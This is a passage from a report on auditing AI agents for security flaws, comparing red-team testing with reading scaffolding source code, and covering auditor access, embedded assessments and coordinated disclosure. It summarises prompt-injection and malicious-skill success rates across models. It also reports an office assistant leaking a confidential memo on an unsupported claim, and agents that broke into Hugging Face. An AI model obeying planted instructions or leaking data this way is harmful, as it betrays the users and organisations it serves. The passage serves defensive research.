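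Even with a full list of tools, testing by attack did not show whether many of them were vulnerable. AgentDyn, a more complicated benchmark, has 63 tools that can change something, such as placing an order or altering a code repository. ASPIRE's successful attacks used 27 of them. The other 36 may be well protected, or ASPIRE may not have found the right sequence of steps. Someone with the source code could inspect the checks on all 63.

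### What code can't show about the model

Reading the scaffolding can show what would happen if a model obeyed planted text, but not how likely the model is to obey. In the competition, participants attacked different models in the same scenarios, and their success rate was 17 times as high against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5. An auditor who read only the scaffolding could not have predicted this difference.

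A model's behavior in one agent is also a poor guide to its behavior in another. In the AgentVigil tests, handwritten attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 8% of the time on AgentDojo's tasks and 51% of the time on web-browsing tasks, though the attacks and goals differed as well as the agents. To learn how an agent behaves, testers therefore have to run the whole agent with the model it will use.

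The choice of attacks matters as much as the choice of model. *VeriGrey* tests ten malicious skills, or add-ons, for OpenClaw. With each of three models, only one of the ten worked in its original form. After VeriGrey modified the skills, using up to 20 runs for each, ten worked with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. A red team that tried only the originals would have concluded that OpenClaw was fairly safe from this kind of attack, and reading OpenClaw's code wouldn't have corrected that impression.

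Long tasks add another uncertainty. In the run where Promptfoo obtained the confidential memo, the office assistant refused for three rounds. In the fourth, it accepted an ordinary member's unsupported claim to have approval. It then asked a second agent for the memo without mentioning who wanted it, and posted the contents to the group. An auditor could have learned from the code that the two agents were allowed to talk, and could then have looked for a check on who was asking. But nothing in the code suggests that the model would refuse for three rounds and comply in the fourth. In the same study, a coding agent protected a secret key through all ten rounds of a similar attempt.

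When an agent condenses its history during a long session, the model usually writes the summary and may leave out a restriction the user set hours earlier. Finding out how often this happens requires long test runs, so the competition's single-turn attacks couldn't have revealed these omissions.

Finally, an agent's behavior can change without any change to its scaffolding. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition and retried them on several models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the competition. Some were collected because they had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the real improvement is probably smaller. A model's settings can also matter, as the attacks worked 30% of the time on Kimi K2 when it reasoned before answering and 35% when it didn't.

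Findings from a code review stay valid longer than red-team results because updating the model doesn't change the scaffolding code. A missing permission check is still missing when the model gets better at resisting attacks, but a red team whose results depended on the model's caution has to repeat its tests after every model update.

### The missing comparison

Existing experiments only partly measure how much an inside view adds. VeriGrey gives the two programs it compares the same agent and budget, but its inside view is only a record of tool calls. AgentFuzz's test with generic prompts removed only one use of the code. The studies that gave AI testers the same tasks with and without source code mostly concerned ordinary software.

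A direct test would randomly assign testers to three groups. One would have only the running agent, one would also have a record of its tool calls, and one would have the full source code as well. All three would attack the same agent with the same version of its model, and time spent reading code would count toward the time limit. Someone who didn't know which group each report came from would check whether the reported flaw was real.

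GreyZone already has much of what such a test needs. Its applications are open source, the researchers can reset each one to the same starting state, and a separate program checks whether an attack caused harm. The testers would have to be able to use the code, so they would probably be people or coding agents such as Codex, not the four services that Zhou and colleagues tested.

GreyZone checks for 46 violations that its researchers chose in advance, so a tester who found a different flaw by reading the code would get no credit for it. Finding such unexpected flaws may be the main benefit of having the source.

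The test would also have to be larger. Each service made 138 runs in GreyZone. With groups that size and a success rate of about 25%, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of roughly 15 percentage points or more. Yang and colleagues found an average gain of 7 points when they gave AI testers the source code of ordinary applications. Detecting a gain that small would take about 650 runs per group, even if every run were independent.

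## Who should get the code, and does access help attackers too?

Source code that helps a red team find a flaw can also help an attacker find it, so the case for showing an agent's code to auditors is stronger than the case for making it public. How much stronger depends mainly on whether attackers can get the program anyway and how quickly fixes reach users.

### The argument for deeper audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't examine an AI system rigorously if all they can do is query it. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones they think of. A developer who knows the tests can correct the system's answers to those tests and leave the underlying problem in place. When auditors find a failure, they can learn little about its cause from the output. A weak audit can also do harm by making people trust a system they shouldn't.

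Most of the paper's technical evidence concerns access to a model's weights, which auditors can use without the scaffolding's code. With the weights, they can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. They can study how the model represents a concept internally. They can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

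The paper gives practical reasons for sharing code and documentation with auditors. Retraining a model takes carefully tuned code and settings. Developers may have spent weeks or months getting these right, so auditors save time by using them. Documentation can reveal shortcuts in development. The developer's own test results help auditors decide what to test next, and records of design decisions make it easier to hold the developer responsible.

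These arguments are mainly about how a developer trains a model, with code as background information, but an agent's scaffolding is part of the running system. Casper and colleagues come closest to this case when they compare black-box auditing to evaluating software without reading or modifying its source code. Their analogy literally describes black-box auditing of an agent. Better evidence for reading scaffolding comes from flaws such as the one in PraisonAI's approval step, which reported that it had rejected a tool call after the tool had already run.

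While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable for questions such as how often a model obeys planted instructions, but not for questions such as whether a permission check covers every tool.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because the results show how the system behaves. It also argues that black-box access carries fewer risks than fuller access. It leaves open when an audit needs more.

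### Sharing code securely

Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to limit leaks. Auditors could run their analyses on the developer's servers, through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. They could also write tests using a mock version of the system for the developer to run on the real one. For fuller access, auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts could include confidentiality terms and rules against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues also note that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry secrets to a competitor, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

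The remote interface suits weights better than scaffolding. An auditor can learn a lot by running calculations on weights without seeing the weights themselves, but a code reviewer has to read the code. The reviewer can then remember a mistake in it without copying anything, so secure rooms and contracts matter more for scaffolding. But a leak of scaffolding harms a company less than a leak of weights, because the thief still doesn't have the model. OpenAI already publishes Codex's scaffolding.

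### What outside evaluators get now

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, including Casper, 2026) says that most outside evaluators still test leading models through an interface. It recommends *embedded assessments*, which give independent evaluators employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents.

In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

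Both companies have since expanded these arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announces "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI's protocols include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, much like the physical and legal safeguards that Casper and colleagues proposed.

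It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic shares its scaffolding code. OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), includes "source code", but that could mean the code for training, testing or running agents. Assessors also receive only what their assessment needs. Anthropic's phrase "employee-like access" is no more specific, since employees of large companies can't necessarily read every program. In September, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

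The planned work at OpenAI mostly concerns models rather than the software around them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, and METR will look for misbehavior in a large training run. METR has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring, which is closer to testing scaffolding.

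Charnock and colleagues go further, recommending that every embedded assessment cover the permissions and security controls on a company's internal agents, including whether the agents can get around them. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, which would probably let them read the scaffolding. A company that refused a request would have to give its reasons.

Access also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*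 (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Redactions may be less of a problem for scaffolding flaws, because a company has less reason to hide a flaw it has fixed.

### What government testers achieved in 2025

Earlier tests by two government institutes show how much testers can do with partial inside information. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI understand the system's architecture, and CAISI later attacked the released version.

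CAISI found two vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through the model, which worked about half the time. In some circumstances, the combined attack could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A team that examined only the model or only the software would probably have missed the full attack.

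The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent. The institute could use unreleased prototypes, read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and have some protections switched off to study the others separately. Switching protections off addresses the complaint by Casper and colleagues that outsiders can't test a filter on its own. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the product's code and configuration and in the training of its filters.

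Both institutes also tested the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the testers received the filters' numerical scores, details of their design and a record of known vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the documentation let the testers choose promising targets instead of "searching blindly". One of their attacks led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards rather than block that attack alone.

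Neither company's account mentions source code. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received "non-public tooling and safeguard details", but not that it read the code. These cases suggest that design details and a cooperative developer can be very useful even without the code. But nobody ran the same tests without the extra access, and the companies had an interest in describing the work as a success.

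### Does secrecy protect an agent?

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains its complete design, as long as the key remains secret. A design is hard to keep secret and slow to replace because many people and machines use it, while a key is easy to change. Security engineers now apply this idea, known as *Kerckhoffs's principle*, to software in general.

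Some of an agent's protections can meet this standard. If a tool accepts only certain numbers, as the one in Bisheng does, an attacker gains little by reading the check. Other protections become weaker when attackers can read them. For example, an attacker who reads an incomplete list of forbidden settings can see which dangerous ones are missing.

Filters and instructions that rely on a model's judgement are the hardest case, because developers can't yet guarantee that a model will withstand an attacker who knows how the defense works. Secrecy can provide some protection by forcing attackers to practice on the live system. Toward the end of its work with OpenAI, the UK institute could defeat the full set of safeguards, but only after triggering many alerts. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the tests, and a real attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding. If attackers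 could run an exact copy of the safeguards, they could practice without alerting the developer.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers shouldn't depend on secrecy, but they don't have to publish their code. The usual argument for publishing is that more readers will find more flaws. OpenClaw's hundreds of advisories support this, although publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the flawed part. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL's public code for about two years before researchers reported it.

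AI makes reading code cheaper for attackers as well as defenders. Running AgentFuzz on an agent cost only a few dollars in model fees, which almost any criminal could afford. But AI also makes secrecy less effective, because it can help people understand a compressed program, as it helped Beber understand Claude Code. Withholding the source of software that runs on users' machines therefore mostly delays capable attackers rather than stopping them.

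Publishing code also makes slow updates more dangerous. When an open project fixes a flaw, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find it, then attack people who haven't updated. Zhang and colleagues traced most of OpenClaw's advisories to the faulty code this way, and an attacker could do the same. Closed software also has this problem, to a lesser degree. The WannaCry attack spread through Windows computers in 2017, about two months after Microsoft released a fix. A hosted agent such as ChatGPT Agent avoids most of the delay because the company can update it for everyone at once.

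### Publication, contracts or internal review

Internal review is the easiest option to arrange, and it lets the company fix flaws before anyone outside sees the code. But internal reviewers may share the programmers' assumptions. For example, it was an outside firm that challenged the assumption that had led Claude Code to skip deny rules. Outsiders also have to take the company's word for what the review found.

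Access under contract brings in people with different assumptions while limiting the risk of a leak. It also lets testers examine things a company would never publish, such as unreleased safeguards. But few people read the code, and their time is limited. The company usually chooses them and may control part of what they publish. To reduce this last problem, Charnock and colleagues propose limiting redactions to sensitive information and having evaluators state whether the redactions affect their conclusions.

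Publishing all the code lets the most people inspect it, including users who want to check a particular protection before relying on it, and the review doesn't depend on which auditor the company chooses. But publication also lets attackers read the code, and it can bring in more reports than maintainers can handle.

Companies can combine these options. The case for publication is strongest for scaffolding that people install themselves, since attackers can already reverse-engineer it. A review under contract before release would give the maintainers a head start on fixing vulnerabilities. For hosted agents, and for filters that attackers could defeat by practicing on a copy, sharing the code under contract looks better than publishing it. No experiment has compared the three options, so these judgments rest mostly on argument.

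### Coordinated disclosure

No matter who has access to the code, anyone who finds a flaw has to decide when to reveal it. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder reports it privately to the software's maintainers, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes the details. Publishing immediately would help attackers before users could protect themselves, while never publishing would leave users unaware of the risk and give a slow company no reason to hurry.

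Finders should send maintainers enough detail to reproduce the flaw, avoid touching other people's data, and keep the details private until the agreed date. Maintainers need to provide a private way to report flaws, respond promptly, fix the problem, and tell users which versions are affected. They also should not threaten finders who act in good faith.

A deadline keeps maintainers from delaying forever. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days for a fix. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can update.

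This process is harder when several agents share a flaw. The command-checker defects that Li reported, for example, affect eight coding agents. If one vendor releases its fix early, attackers may learn where to look in the other products. Waiting for the slowest vendor is also risky, because AI auditors make it more likely that someone else will find the flaw in the meantime.

The process works less well for flaws in a model's behavior. A single prompt injection may work on models from several companies, and a project such as OpenClaw may decline the report. The finder may then have to notify the model's developer and the makers of the agents that use it, with no guarantee that any of them will take responsibility for fixing the flaw.
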